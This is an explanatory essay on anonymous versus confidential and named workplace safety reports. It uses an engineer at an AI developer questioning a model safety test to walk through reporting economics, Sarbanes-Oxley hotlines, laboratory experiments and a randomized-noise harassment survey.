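# Anonymous Safety Reports: Willingness to Report Versus the Ability to Investigate

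## What anonymity changes about a safety report

An anonymous safety report is a warning about a danger at work from someone whom neither the recipients nor the investigators can identify. Employers and regulators accept such reports because people often fear for their jobs if they report a problem under their own name. But anonymity also makes it hard to ask the author what they meant. Much of the research on this trade-off comes from accounting, where a typical report alleges fraud. AI developers face the same trade-off, but their employees may report that they think a safety test was too weak, which is a different kind of claim to investigate than fraud.

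### Named, confidential and anonymous reports

Suppose an engineer at an AI developer notices that colleagues ran a safety test on an older version of a model than the one about to go on sale. A signed email to the head of safety would be a named report, because the investigators would know who wrote it and the name would not be kept secret. If the engineer instead told an ombudsperson, who passed on the facts but withheld the name, the report would be confidential. An unsigned letter left on the head of safety's desk would be an anonymous report. *Whistleblowing management systems* (2021), a guideline from the international standards body ISO, makes the same distinctions but calls a named report "open".

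A two-way anonymous channel lets investigators and an unidentified reporter exchange messages. For example, an engineer files a report through a website that issues a case number and a password. A week later they log in, find a question about which test run they mean, and answer it without giving a name. U4's *Responses to common challenges encountered when establishing internal whistleblowing mechanisms*, a review from an anti-corruption research centre, describes systems that issue such credentials so that reporters can later prove a report was theirs. This depends on the reporter coming back. The follow-up rate is the share of anonymous reports whose author returns to the system at least once. When it is low, many of the investigators' questions go unanswered.

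Marcum and Young (2019) write in *Blowing the Whistle in the Digital Age* that many channels companies call anonymous are only confidential. They imagine an employee who types a complaint on an office computer, prints it on an office printer and mails it. The employer finds the invisible marks the printer left on the page, checks the system logs, and later dismisses the employee without mentioning the letter.

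Often an employer can identify the author from the report's content alone. U4 notes that if only a few employees had access to the information, one of them must be the source. Protect, a British charity that advises whistleblowers, adds that anonymous reporting systems often cannot warn people which details would identify them. The engineer in the example is at risk of being identified this way, because perhaps five people know which version of the model went into the test.

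### Four stages from worry to answer

Worries about anonymous channels usually concern several stages of a report. The accounting paper *Intentions to Report Questionable Acts* (Kaplan and Schultz, 2007) identifies three: whether the observer reports at all, how seriously the organization treats the report, and how thoroughly it can follow up. A useful fourth is whether the matter is ever resolved.

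Anonymity is most likely to help with the decision to report, since an employer cannot easily punish someone it cannot identify. Marcum and Young cite a study by Joyce Rothschild and Terance Miethe in which 69% of the whistleblowers had lost their job or had to retire. That figure probably overstates the risk to an engineer who questions a test, but people decide whether to report based on what they fear will happen. However, Transparency International's *Open, confidential or anonymous reporting?* explains that some organizations warn they may be unable to give anonymous reporters the usual protection, because no document links the worker to the disclosure. If colleagues correctly guess who made a report, that employee may no longer be anonymous and may also be unable to prove they made it.

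The report next reaches a receiver, someone who judges it and decides whether to investigate, such as a compliance officer or a safety lead. Kaplan and Schultz adopt an argument from the whistleblowing researchers Janet Near and Marcia Miceli that receivers may discount a person unwilling to face the accused. In a 2006 opinion, the Article 29 Working Party, then the European Union's advisory group of data-protection authorities, also warned that people may focus on who sent an anonymous report and suspect malice, instead of examining what the report alleges. Anonymity might also make a report more credible if the sender is a junior employee or a known complainer.

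Investigators then test the report. Their progress depends on its investigability, meaning how far the information and contact it provides allow anyone to check and settle it. Near and Miceli also argue that if an anonymous report is incomplete, the recipient has nobody to ask for the missing information. *Anonymity and unnamed concerns*, guidance from INWO, the whistleblowing ombudsman for Scotland's health service, likewise warns of significant gaps in the information that an investigation needs.

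Some of those gaps are deliberate. A reporter who fears recognition has good reason to leave out the date, the test run and the names of the people in the room, which are the details an investigator would want. Transparency International notes that organizations can urge anonymous reporters to include as much detail as possible. That is sensible for the organization, but it puts the reporter at greater risk of being identified.

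Others hold back only at first. According to National Law Review's *A high number of internal whistleblowers “reflects a positive feedback culture”*, a study of nearly two million internal reports at more than a thousand US-listed companies found that many employees first send a complaint with little detail to see whether they can trust the recipient, and tell the rest later. If so, a one-way channel may receive only the first complaint.

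Settling a concern means reaching a reasoned answer and acting on it where action is due. The answer may be that the reporter was mistaken. A count of settled concerns therefore differs from the substantiation rate, the share of investigated reports that investigators find wholly or partly correct. (Sources disagree about what belongs in the denominator of that rate, which makes published figures hard to compare.)

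At this last stage, U4 recommends telling reporters which allegations the organization investigated, which it did not, and why. A named reporter can object if the answer missed the point, but an anonymous reporter with no way back into the system may never see the answer and may reasonably conclude that nothing happened. U4 also cites a finding by Protect that employees may raise an issue twice but rarely raise it a third time if nobody acts.

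### The chain as a product

The four stages fit into one line of arithmetic:

**concerns resolved = people with a concern × chance of reporting × chance that a receiver takes the report up × chance that investigators settle it**

Each chance applies only to the reports that passed the previous stage. Because the terms are multiplied, an organization can gain a lot at the first stage and lose all of it later. The table shows this with invented numbers for a company that accepts only named reports and one that accepts only anonymous ones.

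| | Named reports only | Anonymous reports only |
|---|---|---|
| People with a concern | 100 | 100 |
| Chance of reporting | 20% | 40% |
| Reports | 20 | 40 |
| Chance that a receiver takes the report up | 80% | 50% |
| Reports taken up | 16 | 20 |
| Chance that investigators settle it | 75% | 50% |
| **Concerns resolved** | **12** | **10** |

Anonymity doubles reporting here, but the company resolves two fewer concerns. A named report has a 60% chance of being resolved (0.8 × 0.75), and an anonymous one has a 25% chance. Doubling the number of reports resolves more concerns only if an anonymous report is more than half as likely to be resolved as a named one. The result is also fragile. If a two-way channel raised an anonymous report's chance of passing the final step from 50% to 65%, the company would resolve 13 concerns, one more than with named reports.

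The formula's main weakness is that it counts every concern as equal. Rothschild and Miethe, whom Marcum and Young quote, found that retaliation was most likely and most severe where the wrongdoing was most systemic. People who will report only anonymously may therefore know about the worst problems, and resolving ten of their concerns could easily be worth more than resolving twelve ordinary ones. The formula also leaves out the harm that a false accusation does to the accused.

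### Displacement

Most companies add an anonymous channel alongside the named ones, so few face the choice in the table. Some people who would have given their names then switch to reporting anonymously, which is called displacement. Kaplan and Schultz found it in an experiment with evening MBA students, who said they were less inclined to report to management or internal audit when an anonymous channel was also available. Such stated intentions are weaker evidence than actual behavior.

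Displacement occurs when someone who would have reported by name reports anonymously instead. It is separate from the effect on willingness to report, because the company would have received the report anyway. The anonymous version is harder to investigate.

In the invented example, the company resolves 12 of the 20 named reports. If a hotline draws in 20 more people who would otherwise have kept silent, and the company resolves 25% of their reports, the total rises to 17, provided that all 20 original reporters keep giving their names. Each one who switches to the hotline has a 25% chance of an answer instead of 60%. If 8 switch, the total falls to 14.2, and if all 20 switch, it falls to 10, the figure in the right-hand column of the table. With these figures, the hotline increases the number of resolved concerns if it attracts more than 1.4 new reporters for every named reporter who switches.

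A company's hotline statistics don't show how many anonymous reporters would otherwise have said nothing and how many would have told their manager in person.

### Why companies have anonymous channels

The main cause is an American accounting law, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after Enron and WorldCom collapsed. Section 301 of the Act (U.S. Congress, *Public Law 107-204*, 2002) requires each listed company's audit committee, the independent directors who oversee its accounts, to set up procedures for the "confidential, anonymous submission" by employees of concerns about questionable accounting or auditing. Companies that don't comply can lose their stock-exchange listing.

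When the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) put the section into effect in 2003, it reasoned that an audit committee depends partly on management for information. Management may have little incentive to report its own questionable practices, and employees may keep quiet for fear of reprisal. Most listed American companies had to comply by the end of October 2004, and foreign and small ones by July 2005.

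Lipman writes in *Improving the Flow of Information to the Audit Committee* that most public companies set up hotlines as a result, but thinks that in most cases the hotlines have failed to induce managers to go over their chief executives' heads. Technology firms began selling reporting systems to meet the new demand. Marcum and Young blame Congress for the poor quality of many of these systems, because it never defined anonymity or listed the features a system needs to provide it.

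Other rules also encouraged companies to offer anonymous reporting. The US sentencing guidelines for organizations call for a publicized reporting system, which may allow for anonymity or confidentiality, and a convicted company with a good compliance programme may get a lower fine. In Britain, the main financial regulators require firms to let individuals report anonymously, and Freshfields (2023), a law firm, says this led many firms to introduce a hotline.

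European data-protection authorities were much less receptive to anonymous reporting. The Article 29 Working Party told companies to accept anonymous reports only as an exception and not to advertise the option. In the exchange of letters that followed, reported by Compliance Week, an SEC official pressed the American requirement, and the Working Party's chairman, Peter Schaar, answered that anonymous reporting could only increase the risk of frivolous or slanderous reports. He also conceded that anonymity is sometimes the only safe way to raise a concern. The later EU directive on whistleblowers lets each member state decide whether organizations must accept anonymous reports, as Transparency International's *Anonymous whistleblower reports support civil courage* points out.

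Congress focused mostly on the first stage of the chain. Section 301 requires procedures for the "treatment" of complaints, but the SEC declined to prescribe any, arguing that a tiny company and a multinational need different ones. Law Journal Newsletters' *What to Do When an Audit Committee Complaint Arrives* (2005) observed that neither the Act, the rules, nor the extensive commentary on them addressed what a committee must do after receiving a complaint.

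Section 301 also covers only accounting and auditing. It requires a listed AI developer to provide an anonymous route for concerns about its revenue figures, but not for concerns about a model's safety test. Laws aimed at AI developers could separately require that.

### Misconduct and technical dissent

The accounting origin of these channels matters because of the sort of question they were built to answer. An anonymous note alleging that a sales manager booked a sale that never took place points to something investigators can look up. The contract exists or it does not, and the customer paid or did not. They can often finish the job without the author. (Harassment is an obvious exception, since those cases tend to turn on what witnesses remember.)

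Technical dissent is a disagreement about a technical judgment, such as whether a test was adequate. Suppose instead that the team tested the right version of the model, but the engineer thinks the test conversations were too short to bring out the behaviour the team was looking for. Documents can't settle this, because everyone agrees on how long the conversations were and the dispute is over whether that was long enough. The answer depends on why the engineer expects trouble in longer conversations. An earlier model might have behaved that way, or it might be a hunch. An investigator who cannot ask the engineer may spend a week refuting an argument the engineer never made.

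The U.S. Congress separated the two kinds of problem in the same Act. Section 301 makes the audit committee responsible for resolving disagreements between management and the outside auditor about financial reporting. Section 204 requires the auditor to tell the committee which alternative accounting treatments it discussed with management, what would follow from using them, and which treatment it prefers. The auditor is therefore identified and explains its reasoning. It can risk being identified because the audit committee, not management, appoints it and sets its pay. An engineer who disagrees with their own manager lacks that protection, and so may want anonymity in the kind of case where investigators most need to talk to the report's author.

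Real reports will not always be easy to classify. The test on the wrong model version could be a mistake, a defensible judgment that the two versions barely differ, or an attempt to hide a bad result. ISO defines wrongdoing as acts or omissions that can cause harm, which is broad enough for all three to come through the same hotline. A receiver who treats the report as an accusation will look for a culprit and, if there isn't one, may close the case without anyone checking whether the newer version is safe.

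## Economic models of reporting and belief

In the invented company above, receivers took up 80% of the named reports and half of the anonymous ones. Prejudice against people who withhold their names could produce that gap, but so could sound reasoning by an unprejudiced receiver, because making it safer to report may bring in more people who are wrong.

### How safer reporting can dilute the signal

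Suppose 100 employees of an AI developer each have a different concern about a safety test. Twenty are correct and 80 are mistaken. If the company accepts only named reports, 30% of the employees with a correct concern and 5% of those with a mistaken one report it. The receiver gets ten reports, six of which are correct.

The company then switches to anonymous reports. Employees have less to fear, so reporting rises to 60% in the first group and 20% in the second. The receiver gets 28 reports, of which 12 are correct. The chance that a given report is right falls from 60% to 43%, although no employee has lied or become worse at judging tests.

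Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of new evidence, shows where the drop comes from. It is simplest in terms of odds:

**odds that a reported concern is correct = odds before the report × (chance of a report if the concern is correct ÷ chance of a report if it is mistaken)**

Before any report, the odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. With named reporting, the ratio in brackets is 30 ÷ 5 = 6, so the odds rise to 1.5, a 60% chance. With anonymous reporting, the ratio is only 60 ÷ 20 = 3, so the odds rise to 0.75, a 43% chance.

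The signal weakened because anonymity doubled reporting among employees who were right and quadrupled it among those who were wrong, not because there were more reports. If it had doubled reporting in both groups, 12 of 20 reports would be correct, still 60%. If it had brought in only people who were right, the figure would be 12 of 16, or 75%. The argument therefore also has to assume that fear deters mistaken people more than correct ones. That is plausible if fear mostly deters people who are unsure, and they are more often wrong. But Rothschild and Miethe found that retaliation is worst where wrongdoing is most systemic, which suggests that some of the best-founded reports are also the most frightening to make.

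What the weaker signal does to the company depends on the receiver.

| | Named reports | Anonymous reports |
|---|---|---|
| Correct reports | 6 | 12 |
| Mistaken reports | 4 | 16 |
| Share correct | 60% | 43% |
| Correct concerns found if the receiver investigates only above 50% belief | 6 | 0 |
| Correct concerns found if the receiver investigates everything | 6 | 12 |
| Investigations needed to cover everything | 10 | 28 |

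A receiver who investigates only reports that are more likely right than wrong now finds nothing. Investigating every report finds twice as much as before, at almost three times the cost.

A 50% threshold makes sense if finding a real problem is worth twice what an investigation costs. That value seems far too low for a serious hazard. The 18 extra investigations find six more real problems, so they are worthwhile if finding one is worth more than the cost of three investigations.

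The people who receive reports may weigh them by their own interests rather than the company's. *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure* (Ercole, 2026) models hospital managers who weigh the cost of acting on a report against the benefit if it is genuine, their liability if they dismiss a concern that later comes to light, and the harm that would continue until then. Managers who expect to move on soon give little weight to the liability or the future harm, so they reject reports that managers who expect to stay would accept.

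The second obstacle in Ercole's model is that managers check whether colleagues back the report, but a colleague who gives evidence exposes their own conduct to scrutiny. Protecting the whistleblower does not reduce that risk for colleagues, so it can increase reporting without increasing the share of reports that managers accept. This result is theoretical, and Ercole illustrates it with well-known hospital scandals but does not test it on data.

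### A laboratory test of whistleblower protection

Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2018) modeled the dilution problem in *Whistleblower Protection* and had 600 people, nearly all students at the University of Hamburg, play the model as a game for money. Each session ran for 30 rounds, and the computer put players into new groups of four every round.

One player, the employer, could gain 50 points by misbehaving at the expense of a third party who made no decisions. An employee saw what the employer had done and could report it to a prosecutor. The prosecutor saw only whether a report had arrived, and decided whether to pay for an investigation. In most versions, an investigation always uncovered the truth, and a guilty employer paid a fine of 60. Finally, the employer could dismiss the employee, who then lost a wage of 40.

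Half of the employees, at random, were worth 80 points to the employer and half were worth 30, while a replacement was worth 70. An employer therefore had a financial reason to dismiss every weak employee and keep every strong one. If reporting protected an employee from dismissal, a weak employee had good reason to report an employer who had done nothing wrong.

Mechtenberg and colleagues compared no protection with protecting everyone who reported, only those whose report led to an investigation, and only those whose report was confirmed by an investigation. In one further version, any employer under investigation suffered a reputational loss, and in another, investigations missed 30% of misbehaviour. The model predicted that protecting everyone who reported would expose all misbehaviour but also lead weak employees to make false reports, and that prosecutors would still investigate every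 report.

| | No protection | Protection for any report | Protection only if misbehaviour is confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak employees reporting real misbehaviour | 76% | 97% | 92% |
| Strong employees reporting real misbehaviour | 64% | 89% | 80% |
| Weak employees reporting when nothing happened | 23% | 81% | 19% |
| Strong employees reporting when nothing happened | 14% | 38% | 5% |
| Reports that prosecutors investigated | 93% | 65% | 79% |

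Protecting anyone who filed a report raised true reporting by roughly a third but roughly tripled false reporting, so the share of reports with real misbehaviour behind them fell from 71% to 58%. Even some strong employees, who were almost never dismissed for keeping quiet, filed false reports every time they could. They were more risk-averse than those who never did.

The prosecutors' payoffs set a threshold between those two figures. Investigating real misbehaviour left a prosecutor 10 points better off than ignoring it, while investigating an innocent employer left them 20 points worse off. Investigating was therefore the better choice only if the chance of misbehaviour was above two thirds. A prosecutor who knew the odds and cared only about points would have investigated every report made without protection and none made with it.

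Actual prosecutors still investigated 65% of reports under protection, though the rate fell from 73% in the first ten rounds to 57% in the last ten. Some probably cared about the third party. Prosecutors who shared money equally with a stranger in a separate game were an estimated 27 percentage points more likely to investigate a report than those who kept everything.

Employees reported more with protection, but multiplying the published rates suggests that the share of actual misbehaviour prosecutors investigated fell from about 71% to about 61%. Employers did not behave any better with protection. Misbehaviour by those with strong employees rose from 42% to 56%, although a difference of that size could be due to chance.

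The right-hand column of the table may be even more worrying for anyone setting up a new channel. False reports were rarer there than with no protection, and by a similar calculation about three quarters of reports were true. Yet prosecutors investigated 79% of reports, against 93% without protection. Mechtenberg and colleagues think the existence of a protection scheme made prosecutors more doubtful. If so, a receiver may distrust a channel even when its reports are good.

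The experiment varied protection from dismissal, not anonymity. With or without protection for those who reported, the employer learned whether the employee had made a report. Weak employees reported falsely to keep their jobs, but an anonymous report can't protect someone's job because the employer doesn't know who made it. The results are therefore good evidence of how receivers respond once reports become less reliable, but weak evidence that anonymity would make reports less reliable.

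Field evidence on workplace safety is more encouraging. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) studied large increases in unemployment benefits, which make losing a job less costly and retaliation therefore less frightening. Employees filed more safety complaints with the regulator, and violations and penalties also rose. The effects were concentrated in firms where retaliation was more likely. This doesn't rule out dilution, since the number of confirmed problems can rise while the share of correct complaints falls, as happens in the invented case when the receiver investigates everything. But it suggests that the regulator did not ignore the extra complaints. These employees were less afraid, which again differs from being anonymous.

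### When an investigation gives the author away

*Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) shows that a receiver can respond too sharply to reports. In the model, a principal wants to stop misconduct, an agent may commit it, and a monitor who sees it can send the principal an unverifiable message. The agent threatens to retaliate against the monitor if the principal intervenes.

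Suppose a manager threatens to retaliate against an engineer if anyone audits the team, and the safety lead audits the team if and only if the engineer reports. The engineer then faces certain retaliation for reporting and none for staying silent, so the threat is as effective as possible. Keeping the engineer's name secret makes no difference, because the manager can infer from the audit that there was a report.

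Now suppose that the safety lead audits 30% of teams that nobody has reported, and 80% of teams that somebody has. Reporting raises the engineer's risk of retaliation from 30% to 80%, a difference of 50 percentage points instead of 100. The manager also learns less from an audit. If the manager initially thought there was a 20% chance that the engineer would report, an audit raises that chance to 40% by Bayes' rule, instead of to 100% as before.

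Chassang and Padró i Miquel call this garbling the information. They conclude that a successful policy must do it and cannot respond fully to every report. (Some survey methods add deliberate noise to people's answers for much the same reason.)

In this example, one report in five leads to no audit, which is hard to defend if the report concerns a dangerous model. But a company can also garble by auditing more teams that nobody has complained about. If it audits every team with a report and 60% of the others, reporting adds only 40 percentage points to the engineer's risk, which is better protection than in the example above. This requires many extra audits. For an AI developer, routinely re-examining a random share of safety tests would serve the same purpose and would probably find some faults that nobody had reported.

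The economic model is especially relevant where an employer can guess who spoke, as with the five people who knew which model version went into the test. Routine audits give those five another believable explanation for the auditors' visit.

Threats also distort the count of reports. A team that files no reports may have nothing to report, or its manager may have frightened people out of reporting. A company that judges its safety by the number of reports must account for how its own responses influence who sends them.

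### Anonymous reporting when little follows

People may also not bother to report if they expect the receiver to do nothing. Krügel and Uhl (2023), in *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire*, tested this with fully anonymous reporting. Their 354 participants played ten rounds in fixed groups of three. Each could take a safe 100 points or choose a riskier option that usually earned 150. Every risky choice carried a 0.3% chance of wiping out the whole group's earnings at the end, which represented outsiders discovering the misconduct.

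In the version with a whistleblowing system, players could report a groupmate's risky choice for a fee of 10 points. The groupmate learned that someone had reported, but not who. A report had a 50% chance of removing the groupmate's 50-point bonus and otherwise had no effect. Players made only 5.5% of the reports they could have made, even though nobody could retaliate.

Players with the whistleblowing system also took the risky option more often, in 56% of choices. Players without a system took it in 42% of choices when the bonus was certain and 30% when they had only a 50% chance of receiving it. The gap between 56% and 42% falls just short of statistical significance, so the evidence that an ineffective system makes conduct worse is weaker than the evidence that hardly anyone used the system.

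Krügel and Uhl then ran the game with 60 more participants and a penalty that was certain and much larger. Reporting rose to 27% of what was possible, and risky choices fell to about 7%. They changed the size and the certainty of the penalty together, so the result doesn't show which change mattered.

The chain of probabilities in the previous section had separate numbers for the chance of reporting and the chance of follow-up. But here, even with complete anonymity, employees' reporting depended heavily on what they expected to happen next. Dilution could not have caused this result, because the rules made false reports impossible.

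Heavier punishment does not always help, however. Pei and Strulovici (2019), in *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility*, model a boss who may abuse several subordinates, and find that a very heavy penalty can make accusations almost uninformative. This is partly because each subordinate becomes more willing to report if they expect others to, so a report reflects a guess about colleagues as well as what happened to the person reporting. They suggest lighter punishment as one solution. For a technical concern, the conflict between these two results may be easy to avoid, because the engineer usually wants a better test, and a company can promise to rerun the test without promising to punish anyone.

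### Honest mistakes and claims that can be checked

In Mechtenberg and colleagues' game, the employee knows whether the employer misbehaved, so every false report is a lie. An engineer who reports that a safety test was too weak usually believes it, but may be wrong. That engineer lacks the incentive that produced most of the false reports in the laboratory.

Honest mistakes can still lower the share of reports that are correct, as the invented case shows, but whether they do depends on how well confidence tracks being right. A newcomer may hesitate to raise a correct objection to a test, while a senior colleague may be sure of a mistaken one. If confidence were no guide to being right, and fear held back only the unsure, anonymity would raise reporting by the same factor among people who are right and people who are mistaken, and the share of correct reports would stay at 60%. These models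 don't establish how engineers behave in this respect.

Real reports also have content, unlike those in Mechtenberg and colleagues' study, which all looked alike to the prosecutor. The prosecutor could judge them only by how often employees report truthfully. A safety lead who reads that a team tested an older version of the model can check the version in the test log, which is equally good evidence whoever wrote the report. Ercole similarly assumes that managers act on grave violations that outsiders can verify, whatever colleagues say.

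A receiver who can check a report quickly needs less confidence in it before looking into it. Suppose a full investigation takes 20 working days and finding a real problem is worth 40 working days, which gives the 50% threshold used earlier. If half a day with the test log would settle the matter, the check is worth making for any report with more than a 1.25% chance of being correct. It then hardly matters whether 43% or 60% of the anonymous reports are correct. The receiver could check all 28 of them in 14 days, which is less time than one full investigation takes.

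The models mostly assume that an investigation finds the truth, and in none of them does talking to the person who reported improve the investigation. They therefore leave out many technical concerns, such as the one about short test conversations, where an investigator needs to know the engineer's reasons.

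## Experiments on whether anonymity makes people more willing to report

The invented company in the first section received 40 anonymous reports instead of 20 named ones, but that doubling was an assumption. To test whether anonymity increases reporting, researchers have mostly described wrongdoing to people and asked whether they would report it. A few have observed what people actually do.

### Imagined fraud

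Kaplan and Schultz found that evening MBA students said they would be less likely to report wrongdoing through internal channels if they also had an outside anonymous hotline. The students imagined working for a manufacturing company. Some could report only to management or the internal audit department, while others could also use the hotline. Each student read three cases, one about falsified accounts, one about theft and one that did not involve fraud, and rated how likely they would be to use each available channel.

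Kaplan and Schultz also varied the quality of the internal audit department, but this generally did not affect students' willingness to use the named channels. A company that improves its named channel may therefore still struggle to get people to return to it.

A company can hear about more problems overall even when named reporting drops. Suppose an employee has a 50% chance of telling management when that is the only option. With a hotline, that chance falls to 30%, but there is a 40% chance that the employee uses the hotline instead. The chance that the company hears about the problem rises to 70%, but the company is less likely to know who raised it. By the first section's figures, this is a slightly bad trade, because the hotline brings in one new report for every report that switches, and the break-even point was 1.4. To judge a real hotline, a company would need to know both its ratio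 of new to switched reports and its break-even point, and it can't work out either from a fall in named reporting alone.

What people know about how their employer handled earlier reports also matters. Kaplan, Pany and colleagues (2012), in *An examination of anonymous and non-anonymous fraud reporting channels*, told participants about an earlier whistleblower who had reported by name. In some versions the whistleblower suffered retaliation, and in some the wrongdoer went unpunished. Either outcome made participants less willing to report by name, but not less willing to report anonymously. When the earlier case had gone well, participants were about equally willing to use the two channels.

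If real employees behave this way, anonymity brings few extra reports to a company with a good record. It may bring many to a company with a bad record, but such a company is also the least likely to act on them.

It is odd that intentions to report anonymously held up here, because someone who expects the wrongdoer to escape punishment has less reason to report through any channel. In Krügel and Uhl's game, players hardly ever made anonymous reports that had only a 50% chance of having any effect. But those players gave up 10 points for each report, whereas the participants here only imagined calling a hotline.

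Financial rewards may encourage reporting more than anonymity does. Pope and Lee (2012), in *Could the Dodd–Frank Wall Street Reform and Consumer Protection Act of 2010*, found that an anonymous channel did not change how likely people said they were to report. A financial bounty raised that likelihood and made people more willing to give their names, which makes a report easier to investigate. But bounties under the Dodd–Frank Act come out of penalties of more than $1 million that the government collects, and an engineer who reports that a safety test was too weak has usually not uncovered anything that leads to a penalty.

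Legal protection for people who give their names has been a poor substitute for anonymity. According to figures that Pope and Lee cite, 491 employees filed claims under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in its first three years, and 3.6% of the cases ended in the employee's favor.

### Whether confidentiality is enough

Most of these experiments compare anonymous reports with named ones rather than confidential ones. Curtis and Taylor (2009), in *Whistleblowing in public accounting*, asked 122 auditors how likely they would be to report a colleague's conduct inside their firm. The auditors considered three scenarios and three arrangements: the firm would disclose their identity, protect it, or never learn it.

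Participants were significantly less likely to report if the firm would disclose their identity. Their willingness to report did not differ significantly between protected identity and full anonymity.

This may be the most useful result in these studies. In the first section's example, 40 people reported anonymously and the company resolved 25% of their concerns, or ten. Suppose confidentiality also brings in 40 reports. The person who holds the name can go back to the engineer and ask what they meant. If the company resolves these reports as often as named ones, 60% of the time, it resolves 24. That rate is probably too high, because investigating without revealing who reported is harder than investigating openly, but even at 40% the company resolves 16.

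A survey of 122 people can easily miss a modest gap, so finding no significant difference between confidentiality and anonymity doesn't show that they are equal. People answering a questionnaire can also take the promise of secrecy at face value, while someone making a confidential report depends on the recipient's discretion. An anonymous reporter is safe even if the recipient is careless or disloyal, provided the report's content doesn't identify the reporter. Curtis and Taylor's auditors were also more likely to report if they trusted the firm to investigate and act, and employees with less trust may not see confidentiality and anonymity as nearly equivalent.

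The wider literature is split. *Snitches Get Stitches and End Up in Ditches* (Nicholls, Fairs and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 217 studies of what makes people intend to report wrongdoing. Of the eleven that looked at anonymity, five linked it to stronger intentions, five found no gain, and one found that the seriousness of the wrongdoing mattered more than the reporting channel.

As Nicholls and colleagues describe them, the five studies that found no gain compared anonymous channels with channels that protect the reporter's identity. If that is right, the two groups of results don't conflict, because anonymity could bring in more reports than a signed email does but few more than a confidential channel. However, the five studies may not all have made that comparison. Pope and Lee's study is one of them, and they describe their result as the effect of having an anonymous channel at all.

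Counting studies for and against also hides how small many of them are. The median study in the review had about 224 participants. Suppose a study of that size splits people evenly between two channels, and 40% of those in the named channel report, compared with 50% in the anonymous one. Anonymity would then bring in a quarter more reports, which any company would notice, but a standard significance test would detect the difference only about one time in three. One should therefore expect several null results even if anonymity has a worthwhile effect.

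### What people do when the report is real

Of the 217 studies in the review, 117 asked people about a hypothetical case, 70 asked for their general views, and only 30 concerned past events.

Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran (2005), in *Whistleblowing in Organizations*, pooled 26 samples totaling 18,781 people and found that the factors associated with intending to report differ from those associated with actually reporting. A feature may therefore change people's answers on a questionnaire but have little effect on actual reporting at work, or the reverse.

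People probably overstate their willingness to report, but this skews the comparison only if they overstate it more for one channel than for the other. Suppose 40% say they would report by name and 60% say they would report anonymously. If only half of each group would follow through, the real figures are 20% and 30%, and anonymity still increases reporting by half. But fear of retaliation is easier to ignore in a classroom than at work, so people may overstate their willingness to report by name more. If only 10% would really report by name while 30% would report anonymously, anonymity triples reporting, and the scenario experiments understate its benefit.

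The experiments could also overstate the effect of anonymity on willingness to report. Someone who reads about an anonymous hotline and then rates how likely they are to use it can guess what the researcher is interested in, and may adjust their rating to match.

Jenkel and Haen counted actual reports of cheating among students in a laboratory. Making the channel anonymous did not significantly change how much students reported. Students reported more when their reward depended on the group's test scores than when it depended on their own.

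Anonymity could still matter at work, because an employee can be dismissed for reporting, while a student who reports a cheat risks only some awkwardness. Reporting rates were also high in both conditions, which left little room for anonymity to raise them. Jenkel and Haen conclude that organizations should say clearly what counts as unethical and ask people directly about it. An AI developer could do that without an anonymous channel, for instance by asking every engineer before a release whether they have doubts about the tests.

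Protection does affect people's behavior when they can lose something by reporting. Mechtenberg and colleagues found this in a game, though the game protected people from dismissal, not from being identified.

### Deliberate noise in a garment factory

The best evidence from a real workplace comes from Bangladesh. In *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023) surveyed 2,245 workers at two plants of a large clothing manufacturer by phone, outside working hours. They asked workers whether their own supervisor had threatened, physically harassed or sexually harassed them in the past year. For some workers, chosen at random, the survey software changed one in five "no" answers to "yes" and left every "yes" unchanged.

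This is the garbling from Chassang and Padró i Miquel's model, applied to a questionnaire. Suppose 100 workers answer and ten of them say yes. The software keeps those ten and changes a fifth of the other 90 answers, which adds 18. The record now shows 28 yeses. A supervisor who gets hold of it and finds a particular worker's yes can infer only a 36% chance (10 ÷ 28) that the worker really said it. The researchers can still recover the total, because they know how often the software changes an answer:

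**share who said yes = (share recorded as yes − 20%) ÷ 80%**

Here the formula gives (28% − 20%) ÷ 80% = 10%, which is correct. Workers who say yes are better protected when the complaint is rarer. If only two workers in 100 actually say yes, about 9% of the recorded yeses are genuine.

Older versions of this method ask respondents to roll a die in private and to answer "yes" on certain numbers, whatever the truth is. Chuang and colleagues, cited by Boudreau and colleagues, found that frightened people say "no" even when they roll one of those numbers, which leaves few false yeses to conceal the true ones. When the software adds the noise, respondents can't undo it, but they have to believe that the software works as described.

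| Type of harassment | Workers reporting it when asked directly | Increase with noise | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 9.9% | 4.5 percentage points | 45% |
| Physical harassment | 1.5% | 4.4 percentage points | 290% |
| Sexual harassment | 1.8% | 4.8 percentage points | 271% |

These figures exclude the yeses that the software added. The relative increases for physical and sexual harassment are so large partly because hardly anyone reported either when asked directly. In absolute terms, adding noise led between four and five more workers in every 100 to report each kind of harassment.

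The workers averaged fewer than seven years of schooling, so some may have been confused. Boudreau and colleagues asked two comprehension questions, and 8.8% of the workers in the noise group got at least one wrong. Counting all of those workers as having answered "no" still left increases of 3.6 to 3.8 percentage points. The script also assured workers that the system was safe, which might have made them more trusting in general. But everyone also answered a sensitive question about leave requests without any noise, and the two groups gave similar answers to it.

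Some workers may also have felt free to make false accusations, which is more difficult to rule out. Boudreau and colleagues assume that nobody did, because reporting harassment carries so much stigma. This assumption is reasonable for sexual harassment in Bangladesh but would be harder to defend for complaints about a safety test.

The experiment did not test anonymity, because the interviewers phoned workers on numbers from the company's personnel records and heard their true answers. Noise gave workers deniability towards everyone else. In a separate comparison, the interviewers did not ask some workers for their production line or their supervisor's name. Leaving out these questions had no clear effect on reporting, but those workers still knew that the caller had their phone number, so the result is weak evidence about a channel where nobody knows who is reporting.

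All the workers had been promised confidentiality, even those questioned directly. Few of them reported physical or sexual harassment until the noise was added, which counts against reading Curtis and Taylor's result as proof that confidentiality is enough. The auditors in that study were professionals imagining a promise from their own firm, while the garment workers had to trust a stranger on the phone with an accusation against their daily supervisor. Confidentiality probably brings in most of the available reports only where people believe the promise.

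Noise also makes it much harder to follow up on answers. Interviewers could ask workers who said yes to a direct question whether they had already complained inside the factory, but they could not ask this in the noise group because the answers were garbled. A company can use noisy answers to estimate how common a problem is, but no one can investigate an individual answer.

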